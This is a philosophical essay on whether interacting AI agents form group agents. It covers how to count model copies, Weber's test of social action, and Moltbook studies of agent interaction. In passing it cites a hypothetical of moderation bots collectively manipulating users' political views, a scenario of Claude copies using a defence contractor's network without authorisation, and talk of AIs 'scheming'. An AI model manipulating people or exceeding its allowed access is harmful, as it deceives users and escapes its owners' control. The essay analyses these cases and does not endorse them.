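# Whether Interacting AI Agents Form a Group Agent

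## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

When many AI agents interact, they may sometimes make up a further agent, or they may be only a collection of programs. Philosophers call a group a group agent if it has goals and a view of the world of its own, distinct from those of its members. Their usual examples are companies, courts, churches and states. Nearly all of these philosophers have had human members in mind, and Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (2024) describes the view that group agents can have other kinds of member as relatively fringe. Computer scientists have written a great deal about systems of interacting programs, but they have mostly studied how the agents interact, as the philosopher Christian List pointed out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and have seldom asked whether the system as a whole is an agent.

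Whether interacting AI agents form a group agent is easy to confuse with two other questions. One is whether the agents have social relations, meaning that each takes the others' behaviour into account when it acts. The other is whether they act jointly, meaning that they do something together. Drivers at a crossroads have social relations, because they watch one another closely, but they don't act jointly. Two people carrying a sofa up a staircase do act jointly, but nobody supposes that they form a third agent. Writers add to the confusion by switching between joint, collective, shared and group agency. It is safest to use "joint action" for what several agents do together and "group agent" for a group that is itself an agent.

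### AI agents and systems of them

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions over several steps. Today, it is usually built on a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, such as a web browser, observes the result and repeats the process. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent, because it doesn't run this loop.

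Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw the line elsewhere in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found the existing definitions nebulous and, instead of choosing among them, selected products for autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct effects on an environment, and generality across tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction and have write access to a computer. Those thresholds suit a catalogue of 30 commercial products, but they are too strict for deciding what can be a member of a group, because a narrow program that only trades shares can still affect the other programs in its market and respond to them.

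A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. They can do this through plain-language messages, structured calls between programs, or shared files that they read and write. Ten agents that work on unrelated tasks and never touch the same material are not a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues count each running copy as a separate agent, even when all the copies come from one specification, because each has its own context, meaning the text and results it is working from. This is an engineer's way of counting, and a philosopher may dispute it.

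### What makes something an agent

Verbs such as "plan" and "pursue" need some care here. When Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans, they mean that it produces output which people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They imply nothing about understanding or intent. A sceptic could conclude that programs have no goals at all, so that groups of programs certainly have none. Whether that follows depends on what it takes to have a goal, and List asks for rather little. An intentional agent, on List's definition, is an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions:

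- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants some. It takes both the belief and the desire to explain why he goes.

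The conditions don't require a brain, but they do require more than a tendency to end up in the same place. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit describes a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. It has to detect which objects lie on their side and adjust its movements to their size, shape and distance. A sunflower that turns with the sun also reaches a goal of sorts, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent because it copes only with changes in the angle of the light. An agent can keep pursuing its goal through more serious changes in circumstances, an ability Pettit calls purposive flexibility.

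A group agent is a group that itself meets the conditions for agency. List argues that some groups do, on the grounds that if we cannot make sense of what an entity does without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields for this kind of reason. Economists explain firms as rational pursuers of profit, and some theorists of international relations explain states in a similar way, so we have a provisional reason to regard firms and states as agents. Describing the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as an agent would explain nothing. Workers on strike are a harder case because they coordinate, may share intentions and bring about an effect together, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. A firm full of quarrelling directors can remain an agent as long as we need to ascribe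 agency to the firm to explain what it does.

The case for a group agent depends heavily on the claim that the members' own attitudes cannot fully explain what the group does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* records the reply that if they can, there is no need to posit a group mind. This objection may be stronger for AI systems than for firms, because an engineer can often read every message that passed between the agents. But an engineer who has read a complete log of ten thousand messages can still be unable to predict what the system will do next, and describing the system as pursuing some goal might give better predictions.

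Philosophers also disagree about what a successful explanation of this kind establishes. Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is one. List regards such success as good evidence, but not proof, that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for groups of AI agents because their behaviour is easy to record, but it is much less clear what would count as a belief of the group.

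### Acting together

An observer can find it hard to tell whether people are acting together or just individually. The philosopher John Searle imagines people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagines dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting jointly, and Searle says the difference lies in what the participants intend.

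People can act jointly without forming a group agent. In an example of Pettit's, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water, form a chain and together pull the child out. Nothing about the group's organisation settles what it would have done if a life raft had been to hand, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One can only guess at what such helpful people would think of. A club or a company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do when things change.

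It also seems possible to be part of a group agent without being committed to its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and does not care about the race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it without being committed to its goal. Pettit would still require human members to go along knowingly with their part. He does not require this of ants and bees, whose colonies act for discernible goals much as a single animal does. An AI agent that carries out its instructions could resemble the employee or the bee, and what the accounts of group agency imply about it may depend on which comparison one accepts.

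Theories of joint action often also draw on the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this but suppose that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that everyone knows it.

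The extra layers change what people can do. Suppose two diners at a picnic both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, which both already knew, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy faces are clean. Neither diner moves at the first ring. Each can then reason that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen this and reached for a napkin at the first ring. So both reach for a napkin at the second. The route a message takes could matter in the same way among AI agents. If a program sends one instruction privately to five agents, all five have the instruction, but none learns what the others have received. A notice on a board that all five read, and that each knows the others read, comes much closer to common knowledge.

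### A team, a panel and a network

Developers arrange AI agents in many ways. Three arrangements make good test cases, because something different holds the agents together in each.

In a managed team, a lead agent divides a task among subagents, often copies of one model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research system on this pattern. Suppose a user asks how six countries license nuclear reactors. The lead agent gives each subagent one country, the subagents search at the same time, and the lead agent writes up their results. No subagent has to be told that the others exist. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, found that organisations rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose, though coding assistants did start their own worker agents.

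In a voting panel, several agents judge the same questions and a rule combines their answers. No agent is in charge, and the agents don't need to communicate with each other. For example, five agents might read an insurance claim and judge whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this kind of damage, and whether the insurer should pay. The majority view on each question becomes the panel's view.

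In an open network, agents with different owners exchange messages on a shared platform. For example, a household's agent might bargain with the agents of several repair firms to get a boiler mended this week. Shared technical standards such as Agent2Agent make such dealings practical, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats a new economic layer of these agents as inevitable. The number of agents in a network can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

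*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) classifies systems of language-model agents as centralised, decentralised or hybrid. The managed team is clearly centralised and the open network decentralised. The panel is harder to classify because its members judge as equals, but a fixed rule determines the final decision.

Comparing the team to a firm and the network to a street full of pedestrians does not settle whether either is a group agent. The team is a less clear case than the comparison suggests. If the lead agent's plans account for everything the team does, the natural conclusion is that there is one agent with helpers and no group agent. The panel has no leader whose plans could explain everything it does, so it may be the better candidate.

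### What hangs on the answer

A group agent could pursue a goal that none of its members was given. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a termite colony as an analogy. Ascribing the goal of building a mound to a single termite makes little sense, but ascribing it to the colony predicts the colony's behavior very well. The paper's AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out posts that users dislike, but together the bots could steadily manipulate the political views of the whole user population. The example is incomplete by Pettit's standard, because a drift in opinion is a goal of the group only if the bots would together find another way to produce it when the first way failed.

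In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues cited experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions or took up roles nobody had assigned. Whether those groups were agents depends on the test used. Safety research has concentrated on single systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that this focus could miss the arrival of general intelligence, because it may first appear in groups of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually.

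When something goes wrong, we may also need someone or something to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held nobody adequately responsible. List takes this case from Pettit and expects similar gaps in responsibility with AI. A group of AI agents could bear that responsibility only if the group were itself an agent, and List adds that responsibility requires more than the three conditions for agency.

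The thinkers whose tests are relevant here were answering different questions. The German sociologist Max Weber asked when people stand in a social relationship. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert ask what it takes to act together. Gilbert's answer also bears on group agents, because she thinks that people who commit themselves jointly form what she calls a plural subject. List and Pettit ask when a group is an agent. So do Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, where they examine whether we can predict a group's behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Because the questions differ, a system could pass Bratman's test and fail List and Pettit's without any contradiction between them. To apply any of these tests, we must be able to say who the members are, which is not obvious when six copies of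 one model work on a single request.

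## Whether a system of AI copies contains several agents

The members of a committee are easy to count, because each person has one body and one memory. Kulveit points out in *The Pando Problem* that much of the thinking about AI safety carries over assumptions about individuality from human experience. When researchers describe an AI as scheming or trying to preserve its goals, they imply that some definite thing is doing so, but it is often unclear what that thing is. Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspens in Utah, is a single clone with a shared root system. Someone measuring timber would count the trees, while someone studying how aspens reproduce might count the whole grove as one organism.

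AI copies raise a similar difficulty. Training a language model produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. A company can run the same weights many times at once, and each run, or instance, works from its own context. Instances can also have different tools, stored notes and role prompts, which are instructions such as "you are a careful reviewer". Physical location doesn't help to tell instances apart, because a single conversation can move between computing chips around the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Count AIs*), and one chip can serve many conversations.

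Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own tasks and memory. The small, cheap models that probed the routers might be only appendages of the others.

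### The candidate units

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper about how people recognise an AI's character, lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with its surrounding software and situation. Choosing the collective would beg the question here, because it assumes that the copies make up one thing. The other units give very different counts for the same team.

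The simplest count is one agent per model. The weights hold most of what makes Claude behave differently from another company's model, and they persist after a conversation ends. But List's conditions for agency fit the weights badly. In the team that compares how several countries license nuclear reactors, one subagent is researching Canada and another is researching France. The weights encode general facts about both countries, but nothing in them represents either task as the current one. Each subagent's context contains the brief and search results that explain what it does next.

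In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also rejects the model as the unit for counting agents. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these are virtual entities, each tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than abstract models or hardware instances. In a lecture on the same theme, he compares them to the office workers in the television series *Severance*, whose memories of work and home are surgically separated. Each worker has one brain, but viewers readily treat the worker as two people. By this standard, ten copies with ten separate threads are ten quasi-agents.

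The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for dwelling on the mechanics and leaving out phenomenology, meaning what the encounter is like for its participants. That may be a fair criticism of a theory about chatting with an AI, but it matters less for a managed team, where most messages pass between programs.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider whether a model's persona, the character it takes on, such as a helpful assistant, should also affect how many agents we count. Researchers have begun to link personas to regions of the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin start from the virtual instance, a run of one model through one conversation. As *This Is So Claude!* summarises their account, the information that the model carries forward from word to word gives the instance something like psychological continuity.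 If the provider switches to another model halfway through, the instance ends, even though the user sees the same conversation continue.

Two other views use the persona to pick out candidate minds. On the instance-persona view, a candidate mind is a stretch of one instance during which the model stays in one character. On the model-persona view, all the stretches in which a model has that character form one candidate mind, whichever instance they occur in. The model-persona view is attractive because the character seems to reside in the model, which produces it again in every new instance. The problem is that two simultaneous instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin admit that the views tied to instances are strange too, since they imply that minds begin and end with bursts of activity while the machinery persists.

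I would put less weight on the persona than on the instance. 

Engineers can produce the same trait repeatedly, but *This Is So Claude!* points out that this doesn't unify the separate runs into one persisting subject. Ten actors who each play a recognisable Hamlet are still ten actors. Beckmann and Butlin themselves regard the evidence on personas as preliminary. They are also looking for minds, while a member of a group agent only needs to meet the conditions for agency.

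The last candidate is the instance plus its stored memory. Many agents save notes that a later instance reads before it continues the work. This unit can outlast any one run, which will matter for whether a commitment can outlast a session. Such units are also harder to count if several instances read and write the same notes.

For a managed team of ten copies, one lead and nine subagents, the counts are as follows.

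| Unit | Members | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Giving some of the work to a different model |
| Running instance | 10 | Starting or stopping a copy |
| Persona across the whole model | 1 | A role prompt that brings out a different character |
| Persona within an instance | 10 | A change of character partway through a run |
| Instance plus stored memory | 10 | Pooling all the notes, which arguably leaves 1 |

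### A search by 949 sessions

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA databases. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang, 2026) describes about 950 Claude agents working in parallel for 21 hours. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the more exact figure of 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours. The figure of about 950 therefore counts sessions rather than agents. The sessions can't all have started together, because agents opened new tasks as they went, and the number running at any moment may have been much smaller.

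Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one research brief, to find new systems involving a certain family of enzymes among 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. The agents filed 19 reports for people to check. Constantin reports that the search ran without human input, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "only high-level direction from our scientists". An expert at the University of Copenhagen has questioned how independent the discovery was, saying that his team had been sharing matching research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That dispute is about credit for the discovery and doesn't affect how many agents the system contained.

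The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, or an average of about 227,000 per session. A single question and answer would need far fewer. All the sessions ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, so there was one agent if we count models and 949 if we count sessions. Anthropic's researchers use both ways of counting. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, credits "agents" in its title, but its abstract describes deploying "Claude Code instances" and then credits "Claude" with identifying the enzymes.

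### One agent in many places

If an agent is simply a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next based on what it has observed, then the singular "Claude" can be taken literally. The 949 sessions shared a policy. Given another session's context, any of them would have continued much as that session did, apart from some randomness in how models choose words. The differences between the sessions would then be differences in what one agent observed in different places.

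The discovery gives this view some support. One session was reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noticed a pattern of repeats. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Every copy of the model has the same machinery, so another session would probably have spotted the pattern if it had read the same sequence. But the shared machinery cannot explain why this session filed the report and the other 948 did not, because that depends on which DNA this session had in its context.

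Defining agents by their policies also has an awkward consequence for people. If someone made an exact duplicate of you overnight, the two of you would have had different experiences by lunchtime, but you would still share a policy, since each would have done the same as the other in the other's place. One of you could lie to the other, and it would be very odd to describe this as one agent lying to itself. The reviewers in the DNA search present a milder version of the problem. If a reviewer rejects a result that the first agent accepts, this definition implies that a single agent both accepts and rejects it at the same moment, which looks like a breakdown in its reasoning rather than an ordinary disagreement between two agents.

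Another argument for one agent appeals to shared goals. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They want thick identity because a penalty can deter an AI only if it sets back the goals of whatever it falls on. For that purpose, it may make sense to treat ten copies with the same goal as a single target. But it doesn't follow that they are a single agent in the sense that matters for groups. Eight rowers who share the goal of winning a race are still eight agents. Arbel and colleagues also allow that a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture, so counting agents by their goals need not give one agent per model either.

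Those who count several agents can point to the copies' separate information and tasks. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* concludes that the parts of a large system will come to function as distinct individuals, because moving data between them takes time and so they have access to different information at any given moment. Even small delays matter in a system that operates very quickly.

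A part of a system needs more than separate information to be an agent. Signals take time to travel through a human body too, but that doesn't make a foot an agent. The part must also have a goal and be able to pursue it by acting on its own information. A subagent with a brief, a set of tools and the freedom to change its plan meets these conditions even if a lead agent wrote the brief, just as an employee is an agent even if a manager sets the tasks. A subagent that receives one question and returns one answer has much less of this ability, and it may be better to regard it as an instrument of the lead agent. Copies with separate information and separate tasks are therefore several agents if each can pursue its task by acting on what it knows. Most of the sessions in the DNA search plausibly met this condition.

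### What each count implies

If the model is the right unit for counting agents, a managed team of ten copies is one agent, not a group. The lead agent's messages to its subagents are like notes that a person writes to themselves, and a review by another copy is a kind of double-checking. The system might still have goals and do damage in pursuing them, but explaining this would not require a theory of groups. This result is somewhat arbitrary, however, because replacing one subagent with another company's model would turn one agent into two, even if the team worked exactly as before.

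If the instance is the unit, the team has ten members, and it makes sense to ask whether they have social relations, act jointly or form a group agent, though the answer to each question could be no. Adding stored memory usually leaves the number at ten but lets a member last longer than one run. The instance, with whatever memory it keeps, seems the best unit for a managed team because a single instance has the information, the task and the ability to act.

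The case for counting the voting panel as several agents is weaker. Suppose five copies of one model read the same insurance claim under the same instructions, so they have no separate information or tasks. If each gives its verdict in a single step and stops, none of them is an AI agent. The panel is then one model answering the same question five times, and this description is even more natural if the copies tend to vote alike. The case for counting several members is much stronger if each copy investigates the insurance claim for itself, or if the panel uses different models.

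The agents in an open network usually have separate owners, tasks and memories, so there are many of them by almost any way of counting. The exception is counting by model, which treats agents that run on the same model as one agent. If a household's agent and a repair firm's agent both run on Claude, then by this method Claude is negotiating with itself when they haggle over the price of a boiler repair. Yet the household's agent may know the most its owner would pay, and it has good reason to keep that figure from the firm's agent.

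## Weber's test: whether each agent acts with the others in view

When a household's agent hides its owner's top price from a repair firm's agent, it has to consider what the other agent would do if it knew. Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, based his definition of the social on whether each person takes the others' behaviour into account in this way. They don't have to like one another, share a goal or belong to the same group. Drivers at a crossroads meet this test, which requires much less than acting jointly.

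### From behaviour to social relationship

Weber counts anything a person does as behaviour, including mere reactions. Behaviour is action when the person attaches a subjective meaning to it. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, stocking up on fuel or working off a fit of rage, and any of these gives the chopping a meaning. The meaning is what the person has in mind, and it need not be correct. Deliberately holding back can also be action.

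Action is social when its meaning takes account of how others behave, so that their behaviour helps to guide it. The others may be strangers, and their behaviour may be in the past or the future. For instance, people accept money because they expect many strangers to accept it later.

Weber compares a collision between two cyclists to a natural event. If the cyclists swerve to avoid each other, or trade insults or blows afterwards, they are acting socially. He also imagines people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. They act at the same time, but each is responding to the rain and would do the same on an empty street. Imitation isn't always social either. Someone who picks up a technique by watching a neighbour, and uses it because it works, is not acting with the neighbour in view. Copying the neighbour because the technique is fashionable would be social. Weber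 admits that an observer often can't tell these cases apart, but he insists on the distinction because other people can cause what someone does without that person taking any account of them.

For Weber, a social relationship exists among several people when each takes the others into account in how they act. Strictly, the relationship is only the probability that they will act this way. A friendship exists as long as the friends are at all likely to treat each other as friends, and a state stops existing once nobody is likely to act as its official or citizen. The probability can be high or negligible, and the relationship can be brief. Weber deliberately leaves open what the probability is based on.

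Conflict, competition and trade all count as social relationships, so the parties don't have to be friendly. They also don't have to understand the relationship in the same way. One person may feel loyalty where the other sees only a contract, and each may be wrong about the other, as long as each acts on some expectation of what the other will do. A swindler and a victim who trusts him therefore have a social relationship.

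Weber holds that, for the purposes of sociology, "there is no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'", though he accepts that lawyers treat companies as persons with rights and duties. He sees a state or an army corps as a pattern in what individual people do or might do. Belief in the state can have a decisive effect because officials and citizens act on it, but the actors are still those individuals. Gilbert criticises Weber in developing her account of the plural subject. On Weber's terms, a set of AI agents could pass his test perfectly and be no closer to forming a group agent.

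### What a program could mean by its output

Applying the test to AI agents raises two separate questions. The first, about orientation, is whether an agent's output changes with what another agent does, or with what it can expect the other to do. An engineer can investigate this by altering one agent's message and seeing whether the other agent's reply changes. The second, about subjective meaning, is whether an agent means anything by its reply, and this kind of experiment cannot settle it.

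Taken literally, Weber's text excludes programs, because he says that action exists only as the behaviour of individual human beings. He also says that we can understand a machine only through the meaning that making and using it have for human action. We understand a loom when we know that people built it to make cloth. In the same way, we might understand the household agent's offer of £150 as the owner's attempt to get a cheap repair. Any meaning in the offer would come from the owner, or from the company that built the agent. The only social relationship would then be between the two owners, who would conduct it through their agents much as two people can by post.

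On the rival, functional view, an agent's output has a meaning if it fits the agent's information and goals well enough for us to see why the agent produced it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, take this approach to agents on the social network Moltbook. They adopt Dennett's strategy of treating a system as an agent, which they say doesn't commit them to the agents being conscious.

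Some of what Weber wrote supports them. He thought that people usually act half-consciously or with no awareness of what their action means, so he can't have required a clear thought behind every act. He defined a motive as something that seems an adequate ground for the conduct to the actor or to an observer. He even left open the possibility that animals act with meaning, since some react to commands and anger in ways that seemed to him more than mechanical. He went no further because there was no reliable way to find out an animal's state of mind.

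The remark about machines also fits some programs better than others. The household's agent may use one firm's discount to bargain with another without its owner ever learning of it. The owner's wish for a working boiler explains why there is a negotiation, but to explain that move we have to mention what the agent had just read. A defender of the borrowed view can reply that a chess computer also finds moves its programmers never thought of, and few people would say it means anything by them. This is a good reply. The functional reading explains how behaviour fits together, whereas Weber was interested in what the actor has in mind, and it is unclear whether having something in mind takes more than the beliefs and goals that List's definition of an agent requires.

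If AI agents orient their actions to one another, they have social relationships on the functional reading, but on the borrowed reading at most their owners do. Researchers can measure whether this orientation is present.

### How agents come to post on Moltbook

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts in topical communities, comment, reply to comments and vote. The rules allow people to watch but to post only through their agents. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer, and a file called SOUL.md describes each agent's character.

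*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner installs a set of instructions from Moltbook, which tell the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Agents that follow the instructions all fetch the same checklist, so one edit to it can change the behaviour of thousands of them on the same day. This is very like people on a street all opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Weber saw that newspapers could affect a scattered public in the same way, with no reader attending to any other.

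Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days. A new limit on how often agents could post took effect at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. The number of posts per day halved when a redesigned checklist appeared at the beginning of March. A rise or fall in activity on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents are responding to one another.

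### How far the agents answer one another

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied an archive of the first nine days, with 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched the text for keywords and found much talk of governance, trade and religion, including a lobster-themed faith called Crustafarianism. They then mapped who had answered whom. Of all comments, 88.8% responded directly to a post, and fewer than one in a thousand were replies to replies. Only 4.1% of the links between agents ran in both directions. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and identity interacted with 38% fewer partners than the quarter of agents ranked just below them.

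Zhang and colleagues call this contrast between social talk and thin interaction the "illusion of sociality". The keyword counts were not strong evidence of a society, since an agent can write about governance without governing anyone. The pattern of replies is more informative, and other researchers found a similar one. In a snapshot of 122,438 posts, Li, Ma and colleagues counted 496,921 comments but only 19,580 replies to comments. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply.

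| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Links that ran both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Up to 4 February | 22,021 | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 4.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | About 120,000 | 3.3% |

The differences between these figures may come from how the data were collected rather than from a steady decline. Zhang's group and Li and Ma covered almost the same days, yet one figure is three times the other. They used different datasets, and researchers who miss some comments will also miss some replies, which lowers the share of links that appear mutual. For comparison with people, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30 to 60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter. But the Twitter figure measures whether users follow each other, not whether they reply, and Holtz's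 19.7% isn't far below it. The four studies do support the conclusion that most agents never heard back from most of the agents they addressed.

That counts against social relationships, which need each side to take account of the other, but not against social action, because a comment can take account of a post even if nobody answers the comment. However, a large share of the comments plainly don't respond to anything, since an agent that pastes the same text under every post isn't taking account of any of them. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact copies of some template, one of which appeared 10,637 times.

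Zerhoudi and colleagues looked more closely at content, using a program trained to recognise arguments. It found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, though a comment such as "welcome" can be a good response without arguing for anything. They also compared vocabulary, dividing the number of words a comment and its post share by the number of different words in the two together. They give the result as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Both are low, but a ten-word comment on a post with a hundred different words can't score above 10%, even if all its words come from the post. About half of the posts that drew any comments got the first within a minute, but this isn't evidence of inattention either, because a language model can read a post in seconds.

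Some comments do vary with what others write. Negative posts attracted more comments, according to *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026). When posts tried to manipulate their readers, Zhang and colleagues classed 17.0% of the responses as philosophical discussion, 7.5% as warnings or other defensive reactions, and 4.9% as compliance. The best candidates for actual relationships appear in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026). Across 4,434 posts and 50,338 comments, language inviting a response was associated with repeated exchanges between the same agents, including the original poster. Such pairs are a small minority. Zhang and colleagues counted 3,083 pairs in which each agent had answered the other, and 142,899 in which only one had.

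### Whether the agents influence one another over time

If agents took much notice of one another, they might change as a result. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by comparing what an agent wrote before and after it commented on someone else's post, using, for example, the 20 posts on either side of the comment. They used a program to measure how similar in meaning each batch was to the post the agent had commented on. If the encounter had influenced the agent, the later batch would have been more similar. On average it wasn't, and the results were much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

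They tested the effect of votes in a similar way. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the top and bottom 30% by score, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards its successes and away from its failures. The movement was no greater than when they shuffled the scores at random. They describe the agents as interacting "without listening".

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record, covering 100 days and about 179,000 agents. The researchers selected 42 active communities and measured whether the posts in each became more alike. Posts converged more than chance would explain in 12 communities and became significantly more varied in eight. The communities' vocabularies also drifted apart. But the convergence disappeared when the researchers looked only at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, which suggests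 that it did not come from members picking up the local way of speaking.

The membership had changed. Newcomers' first posts scored 0.47 for similarity to the community they joined and 0.34 for similarity to a random alternative, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed a little longer, 3.69 weeks on average against 3.40. A community could acquire its own style without any agent adjusting to the others, much as people on a street all open umbrellas when it starts to rain.

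But choosing a community might be social too. Someone who joins a chess club because of the people who go there is taking account of them. Li, Han and colleagues checked whether the agents' public profiles explained the match, but the profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation. The researchers couldn't see the agents' private instructions, which may have told some agents what to write about and where. The pattern may also be limited to the larger, longer-lived communities they selected, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of all communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

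The most likely reason agents change so little is that their character comes from their files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) attributes behaviour on Moltbook mainly to SOUL.md, and describes agents as resistant to social feedback but very sensitive to edits to that file. It is less clear how much the agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that they have no persistent memory across sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature that distinguishes Moltbook's agents from those in earlier simulations. Without a record of past exchanges, an agent can respond within a conversation but cannot treat another agent as an old acquaintance or a known cheat. The inertia may be specific to Moltbook, because language models that interact repeatedly in laboratory experiments do settle on shared conventions.

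Studies of influence are weak evidence on Weber's test, because an agent can take account of another without changing how it acts later. A solicitor can answer a letter point by point, taking full account of her correspondent, and write next week's letters exactly as she would have anyway. Li, Li and Zhou measured the agents' later work, so they could have missed this kind of response. Had the agents grown more alike, that would not have shown that they took account of each other either, since each might merely have picked up useful phrases from the others. To find out whether an agent's comment takes account of a post, a researcher has to examine the comment, and preferably also change the post and see whether the comment changes.

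### How far people steer the agents

Much of what looked like agents responding to one another may have been people talking through them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length, so a low figure means a steady rhythm. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. None of six famous episodes, which included the lobster religion and the manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

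Li checked the method using a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular rhythms. This was well above the usual share, as one would expect if attentive owners were directing those agents.

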